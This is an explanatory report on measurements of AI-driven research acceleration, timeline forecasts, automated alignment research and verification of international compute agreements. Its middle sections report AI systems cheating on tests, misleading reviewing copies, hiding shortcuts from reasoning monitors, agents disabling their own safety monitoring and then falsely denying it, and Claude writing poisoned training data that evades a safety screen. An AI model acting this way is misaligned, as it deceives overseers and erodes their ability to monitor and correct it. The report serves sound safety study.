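### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they interviewed about 15 people and examined test results for released and unreleased models, data on compute and staffing, and employee surveys. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score.

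METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI and sees no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

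Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a far larger speed-up for researchers. Progress comes from both compute and software. If each used to contribute one unit a year and compute still does, software has to contribute three for the total to double. Since Cotra is unsure how much of the acceleration is due to AI, she assumes that software progress has sped up two to three times. In her formula, research labour has to rise by the square of that, or four to nine times, because the supply of experimental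 compute has not sped up. After allowing for ideas getting harder to find, she arrives at about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold speed-up.

Anthropic's own figures for automation are harder to reconcile with a tenfold speed-up. In August, AI was doing only 26% of the company's research without close supervision. If that share took no human time and the rest went at its old pace, research would be 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Most of a tenfold speed-up would therefore have to come from work that people still supervise closely. By the same calculation, research would be ten times as fast once the automated share reached 90%, so the speed-up depends heavily on the last few tasks to be automated.

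The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), offers another explanation for the acceleration. OpenAI's scores on the ECI began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length. Anthropic's scores did not speed up until late 2025, when they did so by a similar amount. Perhaps Anthropic got the same one-off gain a year later. METR agrees that something other than AI assistance probably contributed in late 2025, but it thinks AI accounts for most of the acceleration now, for reasons that are redacted.

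One threshold in Anthropic's safety policy is progress at twice the fastest earlier pace, plausibly because of AI. The company has told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR finds it plausible that Anthropic had crossed a related early-warning threshold by 15 July, but agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models was low at that time.

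### Task lengths in tests and at work

METR also tracks the time horizons of AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take to do it, at which the system succeeds half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. In March 2025 the best model had a time horizon of about an hour. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

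At that rate, by about September 2027 AI would be able to do tasks that take people a month, and by about October 2028 tasks that take them a year. The doubling time looks fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The time horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, which would shift both dates by about four months.

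Progress can be harder at some task lengths than at others, even if the doubling time is steady. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally difficult for AI. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks.

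METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work, and AI did much worse when METR tested judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing tests is part of AI research, so the models' poor results there are a reason not to treat the Opus 5.5 experiment as proof that AI has good taste in general.

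The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the gap between tests and real work undermines forecasts of an imminent intelligence explosion. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's tests with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. The measure is the length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time. For the best models in September, the test-based estimate was 26.7 hours, while Naam's figures for real work were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The companies were not using the very best models, which explains some of the difference, but even for the same models, the test-based estimates were 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google.

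If the gap stayed at 33-fold, it would only push back the forecast dates. Thirty-three is about five doublings, so at METR's pace real work would lag the tests by about 18 months. But Naam finds that the gap grew between June and October. If it kept growing, progress would be much slower on real work than on tests.

Critics have told Naam that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and that some of the tasks may be impossible. If an employee asks AI to find a bug that does not exist, the failure is little evidence of what the AI can do. Naam can't test the claim about Anthropic because it has not published comparable data, and he calls its secrecy irresponsible. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days, as Chan and colleagues note. Both reports could be true, because AI that completes many long tasks may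 still fail at more than a fifth of the short ones. A company that has to check all of the AI's work will also save less time than the successes alone would imply.

### OpenAI's loss record

In November OpenAI published a different kind of measurement, the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before, and OpenAI used part of its own codebase as the test. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which predict loss from the amount of compute, would have suggested a slowdown.

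The timing is consistent with AI having started to improve AI, but also with a simpler explanation. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. One of its executives described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If OpenAI also had spare compute then, loss could have fallen quickly for a few months without much help from AI. A few more models should show which explanation is better, because gains from a backlog of old ideas would eventually run out.

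Loss also misses gains from reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of overall capability (Lorica, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026). Since February, improvement in loss has sped up, but broad capability indices have not sped up in the same way. One hypothesis from METR researchers is that models differ in how well they use longer answers (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

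OpenAI's Pachocki wants companies to agree on limits based partly on loss, and to cross each limit only when they can monitor their models well enough. In response, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, though he sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. A company held back on pretraining could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, or use the wait to find better training methods.

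### Forecasts for 2027 and for 2050

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues say they all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows down. They mean AI that a company would rather use without human researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast in the group, a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

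They used several simple extrapolations as well as a revised version of their full model.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, adjusted to match METR's estimate for November | February 2027 |
| Recent improvement in research taste continues | July or September 2027 |
| AI's effect on research keeps growing with its ECI score | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's automation figures continue to rise | Late 2027 |
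| Davidson's simple model of the loop | Some time in 2027 |
| Staff estimates of their own speed-up continue to rise | Mid-2028 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods use data from Anthropic and several rely on METR's estimate. The full model gives a later date if it must also match a smaller speed-up in May. Davidson's simple model assumes that better software alone can sustain an explosion, which is the point in dispute.

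The group's forecasts have also changed a lot. In December 2025 it pushed back its date for the full automation of coding by three to five years, mainly because it had revised its model. By the spring, Kokotajlo's median for that milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, even his version of the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. The group now interprets METR's finding as a speedup of that size. The model or the measurement may be wrong, and the group thinks the problem is mostly in its model.

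Others have been surprised in the same direction. In August 2025, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* concluded that fully automating AI research before 2028 would probably require a breakthrough large enough to break existing trends. METR's assessment and OpenAI's loss record both look like breaks in a trend, though each could have a more ordinary cause.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports much later dates. It asked a panel when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record of predicting events, said 2047. The panel answered in April and May, before the autumn's evidence. AI could also take over AI research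 well before it could replace every judge and therapist, but if that led to an intelligence explosion within a year or two, the other occupations would not take another twenty years. Most of the panel must therefore have expected either that automated research would come much later than 2027 or that it would not lead to an explosion.

The evidence since then favours earlier dates for automating research. It is a much weaker guide to what happens next, because every measurement comes from companies that still involve people in the work and are still buying chips. A strategy should therefore work across a wide range of dates. Mowshowitz argues that a plan must allow for the crucial events happening in 2027 and have a fallback in case they happen later.

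### How much time each strategy needs

The table assumes that work on each strategy starts at the end of 2026. For the two international agreements, it also assumes that the United States and China could negotiate either one in a year, which would be fast.

| Strategy | Time before it can work | If automation comes in 2027 | If it comes in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending a lead on safety | None, but it lasts only as long as the lead | Ready | Ready |
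| Domestic pacing by emergency order | Weeks | Ready | Ready |
| Domestic pacing under the SAFE AI Act | 18 months after it passes | Too late | Ready for the second half, if Congress acts in January |
| Threat of sabotage | Months to detect a project and respond | Depends on the length of takeoff | Depends on the length of takeoff |
| Verified slowdown (Plan A) | One year of talks, then one or two to install monitoring | Too late | Probably too late |
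| Halt under MIRI's draft | One year of talks, then four months | Too late | Ready from about May |
| Preparing society | Hours for a software fix, years for new institutions | Mostly too late | Partly ready |

A strategy can be ready in time and still fail. A company with a three-month lead could start its pause on time in 2027, but Kokotajlo thinks the safety work would take more than a year. If he is right, the pause would be too short whenever it began. An emergency order would hold American companies back for about a year before China caught up, so on its own it would only delay the problem from 2027 to 2028.

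How well sabotage works depends on how fast AI improves after automation. In the earlier example, an attack finished three and a half months after an intelligence explosion began. With r at 1.5 and a first doubling of six months, the attack would finish before software quality had doubled once. If the first doubling took one month instead, software would already be more than 40 times better by then.

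The two international agreements fail in 2027 unless something else delays automation first. Plan A's initial ban on large training runs could start before the full monitoring system was ready, but it would still require a deal. It also might not be enough if existing models could already do most of the research. Lifland's proposal to pause first and negotiate afterwards would allow more time for the talks.

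A slow takeoff would make missing these deadlines less serious. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes six months, a company that automates its research at the end of 2027 will have improved its software only about eightfold by the end of 2029, when Plan A's monitoring could be ready.

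## Whether alignment can be solved in the time available

A slow takeoff might give alignment researchers several years, and a fast one a few months. Human researchers would probably need longer than either. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo said that even a decade probably wouldn't be enough if only humans did the research. He found it plausible that a billion aligned AI researchers of roughly human ability, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, could finish in a few years.

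Most strategies short of a halt depend on the hope that AI systems somewhat below superintelligence will do the alignment research, with each generation helping to align the next. A company with a three-month lead would need them to finish in that time, while Plan A gives them about five years at expert level.

### The case for automating alignment research

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the work of making AI safe, alongside the one that drives an intelligence explosion. He expects disaster if capabilities research runs at the speed of AI while safety work still depends on slow, scarce humans.

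He argues that it should be easier to build a safe AI that matches the best alignment researchers than to build a safe superintelligence. If people could build a safe superintelligence unaided, they could also build the less capable system and then have its help in building the superintelligence. So people may only need to know how to align an AI about as clever as the best experts.

Carlsmith is most optimistic about research that people can check by experiment or mathematical proof. If an AI proposes a way to make models lie less, for example, researchers can train a model that way and count the lies. Conceptual questions, such as whether a model that is honest in tests would stay honest once it had power, are harder. People can do little except think about them, and they have a poor record of reaching agreement that way, as in philosophy. Carlsmith would automate the experimental work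 first, then use huge amounts of it to develop better ways of checking the conceptual work.

AI could do all of the research without a handoff, with people reviewing the results and stepping in when something looked wrong. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) says that AI does parts of the company's AI research but people are still involved, so a handoff hasn't happened there yet. But human review takes time, and a company with a rival close behind has a reason to do less of it.

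### Judging research that people could not have done

Under this plan, people first satisfy themselves that one generation of AI is not scheming, or secretly pursuing a goal of its own. That generation then helps to gather evidence about the next, and so on up to superintelligence. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl, Irving and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute examine how this process could fail.

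A scheming AI could sabotage the research. The research might also fail to find a solution, but then people would at least know that they had to stop. Bowkis and colleagues focus on the less obvious danger that AIs doing their honest best might still make mistakes nobody notices, so that people deploy a misaligned system believing it is safe.

Training rewards AI for work that people approve of, so where human judgement is poor, the errors that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Other sciences can correct such errors through experiment. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity changed their minds. In alignment, the decisive experiment would be to give a superintelligence the chance to take over, which would be too dangerous to run.

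Researchers therefore have to combine many pieces of indirect evidence, which is easy to get wrong. Suppose an AI produces ten studies of its successor, each of which would miss scheming half the time. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 1 in 1,024. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption and are worthless, the chance of missing it is slightly over 10%, about a hundred times higher. Studies by copies of one AI are especially likely to share assumptions.

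An AI might also favour its maker without saying so. The alignment researcher Owain Evans told the interviewer Qureshi that Claude gave lower estimates of the chance that the AI investment bubble would burst when users mentioned that they might invest in Anthropic, but not when they mentioned Google or OpenAI. A company that asks its AI whether its next model is safe would have to worry about the same kind of bias.

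One proposed remedy is scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. In a debate, for example, two AIs argue over whether a study is sound, and a person only has to judge the step the AIs disagree on. Bowkis and colleagues point out that this step may also be hard to judge, and that existing methods have no good way to combine evidence that shares assumptions. Carlsmith thinks it is an open question how far such help can go, and doubts that it would let average online gig workers evaluate new research in string theory.

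He is somewhat reassured that companies face similar problems when they automate other work, which gives them commercial reasons to solve them. But a company can check whether a new model is more capable by looking at its test scores, so progress in capabilities could continue long after alignment research had become too hard to check.

### Whether AI can be useful before it is dangerous

MIRI objects that an AI able to do the hard part of alignment may already be too dangerous to trust. For example, an AI must be good at thinking about deception to work out how a superintelligence might deceive its makers, and it could use the same skill on its own supervisors.

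Carlsmith replies that an AI capable of taking control from humanity would probably also be capable of alignment research at the level of top experts. It would eventually have to solve alignment for itself, to ensure its successors shared its goals. So he expects that AI will be good enough to help for at least some period before any loss of control.

This argument doesn't show how long the period would be. If AI went from useful to dangerous in three weeks, a company might not notice that the period had begun. A slowdown would lengthen it, and Plan A's pause at expert level is meant to make it last for years. Security helps too, because an AI in a closely watched building can do less harm than an equally capable one with access to the internet. Carlsmith would also use AI to strengthen such safeguards.

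People could try to get useful research even from a scheming AI. Carlsmith calls this "quite scary", since the AI could do worse work than it was capable of, and people would have to recognise good research without relying on the AI's good intentions.

### AI against 28 human researchers

The most direct evidence on automated alignment research comes from an experiment at Anthropic in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten known failures in small open models, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to get around safety rules. Five copies of Claude worked on each failure. Each copy read the literature, proposed a training method and trained a model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the copy then tried again, continuing for up to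 48 hours.

Claude made progress on all ten. Its best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect one. They also improved scores on tests Claude had not seen and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. Their ideas covered seven of the failures, and Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, Anthropic reports that Claude closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the human researchers. The human figure is an average of six people's proposals, and Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people had one attempt each and Claude's result was the best of about 150.

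The fixes may also have made the models worse at following instructions. Anthropic says they did not degrade the models' general capabilities, but scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by roughly 10 to 12 points in five of them. Although each fall was small enough to pass the experiment's statistical check, a fall in all ten cases is unlikely to be chance.

A second experiment came closer to one generation of models aligning the next. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to write training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. Sonnet closed 65% of the gap with about 2,400 examples. Anthropic's full training, which produced the released version of Opus 4.8, closed 72%. Sonnet was working to improve its score on the same kind of audit that produced these figures, which probably inflates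 its result. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvement would last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

The results are good news for the experimental half of Carlsmith's plan. They provide much less evidence about the conceptual half, because people had already decided what counted as a failure and how to measure it. Chen and colleagues warn that an AI has no measure to improve when a failure is so new or rare that nobody has written a test for it.

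The experiment also gives an idea of how quickly AI can produce more work than people can review. Claude proposed 1,601 methods. A person who took one working day to check each one properly would need more than six years, so other copies of Claude did most of the checking. They caught cheating in 39 cases, or 2.4%, and none of the methods Chen and colleagues reported came from those cases. Most of the cheating involved repeating a test in the hope of a lucky score, but in a few cases Claude tried to mislead the copy reviewing its plans.

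### What a model writes and what it does

Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8's misbehaviour still tends to show up in its written reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that such reasoning is informative because developers usually reward a model for its final answer, not its reasoning. Training therefore puts less pressure on the model to hide a bad intention in its reasoning than in its answer.

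In October 2026, Google reported that it had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's reasoning during a small training run that was not part of any product. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's report. Mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

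If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, it would have mentioned 89 of them in its reasoning. If the number then rose by 26%, it would have taken 126 at the end and mentioned 80. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was taking slightly fewer shortcuts when it was taking more.

This was one small run, but in a similar run without the penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed about the same. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) give the result as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. They also report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it.

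Anthropic has made similar mistakes in training models that it released. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists several ("CoT" is chain of thought, a model's written reasoning). In one case, about 8% of the reasoning was accidentally exposed to the training reward, and the error affected three models before anyone noticed. Nobody has shown how much harm this did, but it suggests that a company in a hurry could accidentally damage its own monitoring, which a slower pace would make less likely.

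OpenAI's evidence comes from agents doing real work. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covered the first reports under the company's new disclosure rules in September. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour (Fortune, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026). Later that month it described agents that had weakened its internal safety monitoring during routine tasks, one of which then falsely denied it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). OpenAI said the agents might simply have been too persistent, but it had no satisfying explanation. The cases show that such behaviour happens outside artificial tests, but not how often, because OpenAI chose which cases to publish and its agents carry out a vast number of tasks.

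*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026), Anthropic's October study, bears more directly on the chain from one generation of AI to the next. Balcells Obeso and colleagues told Claude to write training data that would pass a safety screen but still make a small research model misaligned. Claude succeeded after enough practice against the screen. One AI also wrote training data for another in the experiment with Sonnet 5, and a scheming AI in that position might be able to corrupt its successor in a way that a screen would miss. But Claude was following instructions in the October study, and there is no evidence that an AI has done this by its own choice.

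Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished 29% of the time. However, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Google's accident shows why it matters how researchers measure such an improvement. Google could see the unmentioned shortcuts because it examined the solutions themselves, but nobody can yet do this reliably for conceptual alignment research.

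### From today's models to superintelligence

Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, distinguishes whether a future AI could disempower humanity from whether it would want to. Every result so far comes from models that lacked this ability, so their good behaviour is limited evidence of how a system that had it would behave.

The bad results are limited evidence too. A model that cheats on a coding test may only have learned that cheating earns a reward, and the cheating isn't necessarily part of a long-term plan or an attempt to gain power. But it does show that developers can't yet reliably get the behaviour they intend, even from systems they can study and correct. Evans regards today's chatbots as a success for existing methods, but says that far more important decisions will require much greater reliability.

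The results on monitoring probably carry over better to more capable systems. If training can accidentally stop a weak model's written reasoning from revealing its misbehaviour, there is little reason to expect a stronger model's reasoning to stay informative under similar training.

### Results that would favour a short slowdown, a long one or a halt

A slowdown of a few months would make sense if AI could do nearly all the remaining work and people could check it quickly. To help find out, Bowkis and colleagues suggest an experiment in which one team has an AI hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with AI assistance. If the reviewers caught nearly all the errors, even in fields they didn't know well, and if fixes like those in Anthropic's experiment survived long periods of further training, a company could reasonably expect a short pause to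 achieve a lot.

The tests would also have to be short. Claude could try many ideas because each took half an hour of training, but Chen and colleagues expect some serious failures to appear only after an AI has worked for days. If each round of testing took a week, a three-month pause would allow 13 consecutive rounds, however many copies of the AI were available.

The evidence so far better fits the view that alignment needs a slowdown of years. AI is already good at fixing failures it can measure, but it did poorly when METR tested its judgement. Until its judgement improves, people will have to do much of the conceptual work at human speed. Making each system safe may also make it slower to build. Kokotajlo compares this to seat belts and airbags, which add to the cost of a car, and he suspects that nobody can build an aligned superintelligence at the maximum possible speed. But AI's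 judgement could improve quickly, which would shorten the slowdown needed.

The case for a halt would become much stronger if reviewers kept missing the hidden errors, or if an AI corrupted its successor without anyone telling it to. Nobody could then rely on the reassurance that more automated research produced. Good results would not prove that a halt is unnecessary, because an AI that schemed well enough would pass the same tests as an aligned one. This is why many supporters of a halt don't want to wait for the results.

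Carlsmith accepts that alignment may be too hard for any amount of expert-level research to solve. People would then have to give up on superintelligence or wait for enhanced human researchers. He still thinks it would be worth having AI work on alignment in the meantime, because that work could produce the evidence of danger needed to persuade people to stop.

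## Whether a deal between rivals can be checked and kept

Neither the United States nor China would trust the other's claim to have slowed down or stopped. Plan A and MIRI's draft treaty therefore both depend on inspectors, who start by looking for chips.

### Why chips are the easiest thing to inspect

AI chips are easier to track than algorithms, which a researcher can memorise. A frontier model needs many thousands of specialised chips. Very few companies design them, including Nvidia and Huawei, and very few manufacture them, including TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China. The most advanced factories all buy their lithography machines from one company, ASML. Inspectors at a handful of factories could follow nearly every new AI chip to its destination.

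Compute is also easy to measure. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that inspectors can measure operations per second, memory and the connections between machines, so a treaty can set clear limits.

Five American companies owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that about 99% of the compute that matters for AI is in data centres large enough for a government to declare.

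Agreements are harder to extend to chips in small mobile devices. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) describes workable ways to check many kinds of agreement, but Harack expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile AI in areas such as weapons. A treaty might cover the data centre that trains a drone's software but not the drone itself.

### From a declaration to a device on the cable

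Each country would begin by declaring how many AI chips it has and where they are. The other would check the declaration against the sales records of chip designers and factories. Alexander reports in *Introducing Plan A* that the AI Futures Project expects to locate 98.5% of existing chips. It expects to find most of these in enormous data centres and to trace the rest through customer records.

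Comparing two parties' records of the same trade can expose a false one. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the mismatch consistent with large-scale smuggling. But a government that meant to cheat could falsify its own customs figures or stop publishing them.

Satellites and electricity data help find undeclared sites. An H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling, so 500,000 of them would need about 700 megawatts, the output of a fair-sized power station. But newer chips need less power for the same work, and a cheater could spread its chips over several sites. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China builds its secret site under a hydroelectric dam.

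Inspectors then visit the declared sites and count the chips. MIRI's proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would at first give them continuous physical access, because no chip yet has built-in monitoring that a rival government could trust.

Both plans need a way to tell whether a site is running existing models or training new ones, which a count of chips doesn't show. Engineers are working on several methods.

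One proposal is to limit the data that passes between racks, the cabinets that hold the chips. Training a large model takes many racks, which have to keep exchanging large updates, whereas answering customers' questions mostly involves sending text. If each rack could send only 10 megabytes a second, a full update for a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take about 28 hours to send.

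Developers can compress the updates, though. One team shrank each update 146-fold while training Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, on about 20 separate groups of chips. If the same method worked for a trillion parameters, a rack would compute for five minutes and then spend about 45 minutes sending the result. Training would be about ten times slower, but still quite feasible for a cheater. A tight limit would also hinder legitimate services that send a lot of data, such as video generation.

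Inspectors could also record what enters and leaves each rack and re-run a random sample of the work on a separate machine. If the results don't match, the site was doing something it had not declared. The sample can be small. If inspectors re-run one computation in a thousand, a site that carries out 5,000 forbidden ones has less than a 1% chance of escaping notice. But the second machine may need access to the model and its customers' messages, and each country would suspect the other of using it to spy.

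Cryptographers hope to use zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a site ran a computation correctly without revealing the model. In one small experiment, producing such a proof took over a million times as long as the computation, so inspectors could demand proofs for only a tiny sample of the computations.

Most of this equipment exists only as prototypes. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that re-runs computations from a single rack of Nvidia chips. Amodo builds such devices, so it has an interest in promoting the idea. At another company, Lucid Computing, a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes the results, including the failures.

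*AViD Workshop 2026*, FAR.AI's account of a May conference of more than 100 researchers, reports that proving which model a site is running looks feasible with current methods, while proving how much compute went into a training run needs more research. Many of the methods are not ready for large-scale use. The security features already built into chips would probably not be enough alone against a government that controlled the building they were in.

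Time is probably a bigger obstacle than money. Kokotajlo estimates that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that each new data centre would cost 0.1% to 1% more. Friedman notes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the AI Futures Project's own assessment lists core work on inspections and large-scale monitoring as not started or behind schedule. Plan A allows one or two years for this work after a deal.

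Reinforcement learning makes the engineers' job harder. A model trained this way makes a vast number of attempts at a task and then learns from them. A cheater could run the attempts in a monitored data centre, where they would look like ordinary use, and do the learning on hidden chips. Inspectors could hinder this by letting the site load only approved models. Enforcing that rule might require wiping each rack's memory regularly, which in an early test took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes untouched.

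### How many chips China could hide

A passage from the AI Futures Project's study of covert projects, quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* (2026), estimates that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents before allowing for the chance of detection. That is a little under 1% of the roughly 200 million that exist in the scenario at the start of 2029. The secret project in the scenario has about 500,000, or 0.25%. Alexander's figure of 1.5% is just above the top of the estimated range.

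Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That was about 3% of the world's compute, twice the share that Alexander expects to go missing. Epoch AI guesses that journalists and investigators have noticed about a quarter of the diverted chips, but says the share could be anywhere from 10% to 80%.

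The comparison suggests that 1% is optimistic but doesn't refute it. Many of the smuggled chips may be in ordinary Chinese data centres, where inspectors would find them. The world's stock is also growing so fast that the same 660,000 chips would be about 0.3% of the total in 2029. But the smugglers were mostly middlemen working for profit, and a government that prepared for a year and controlled its own customs service could probably do better.

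Outsiders' estimates of China's total compute also suggest how much an inspector could know. One analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk added up chip shipments, smuggling reports, domestic production and rented foreign computers and got 2.7 million H100-equivalents. The next day, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, written by a colleague, worked from the demand for AI services and got 2.8 million. The colleague already knew the first figure and admitted to a lot of guesswork, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Even the small gap between the estimates, 100,000 H100-equivalents, is as large as the secret stockpile that some of Plan A's supporters worry about under a halt.

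### How long a secret project would need

The AI Futures Project calculates that a project with this little compute would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. The time needed depends largely on how quickly better algorithms reduce the number of chips the project needs.

A rough calculation shows how much. About half of the scenario's 200 million H100-equivalents are doing AI research in 2029. Suppose that five companies share them equally, so that each has 20 million. A secret project with 500,000 has a fortieth as many. If algorithms become more efficient by the same factor every year, the time until the project can do what one of those companies could do in 2029 is:

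years = log(20 million ÷ hidden chips) ÷ log(yearly gain)

| Hidden chips (H100-equivalents) | Threefold gain each year | Twofold | 1.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 3.4 years | 5.3 years | 9.1 years |
| 1.5 million | 2.4 years | 3.7 years | 6.4 years |

The secret project would then be as advanced as the companies were when the deal began, and would still have to develop superintelligence.

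Scher and colleagues cite a threefold gain as the recent rate. If 67% of that progress reached outsiders, as the AI Futures Project guesses for Plan A, their gain would be roughly twofold. The gain would have to stay below about 1.45-fold to keep the smaller project waiting for ten years. Plan A therefore needs its limits on algorithmic research at least as much as it needs its chip inspectors.

The result is very different if most discoveries are useless without a large data centre. One participant in the *AI 2040* discussion puts the share of such discoveries at 90%. If so, the gain for a secret project would be only about 1.12 a year, and the smaller one would need more than 30 years. Nobody has measured this share well enough to tell whether it would take 5 years or 30.

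This calculation doesn't cover Steven Byrnes's worry that someone will publish a method that needs hardly any compute. A reader of *Additional research for Plan A* asks what would stop a secret project from working out forbidden algorithms for itself. Limited compute for experiments would slow the project down, but a hidden AI that was already good at research would help it.

For that reason, the date of the deal matters. In the same discussion, the Project's side replies that secret projects are much more worrying if the deal comes after AI has automated coding, and that things look "very good" if it comes a year before. If AI automates coding in 2027, a deal in 2029 would fall into the more worrying case.

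### Who would welcome a tie

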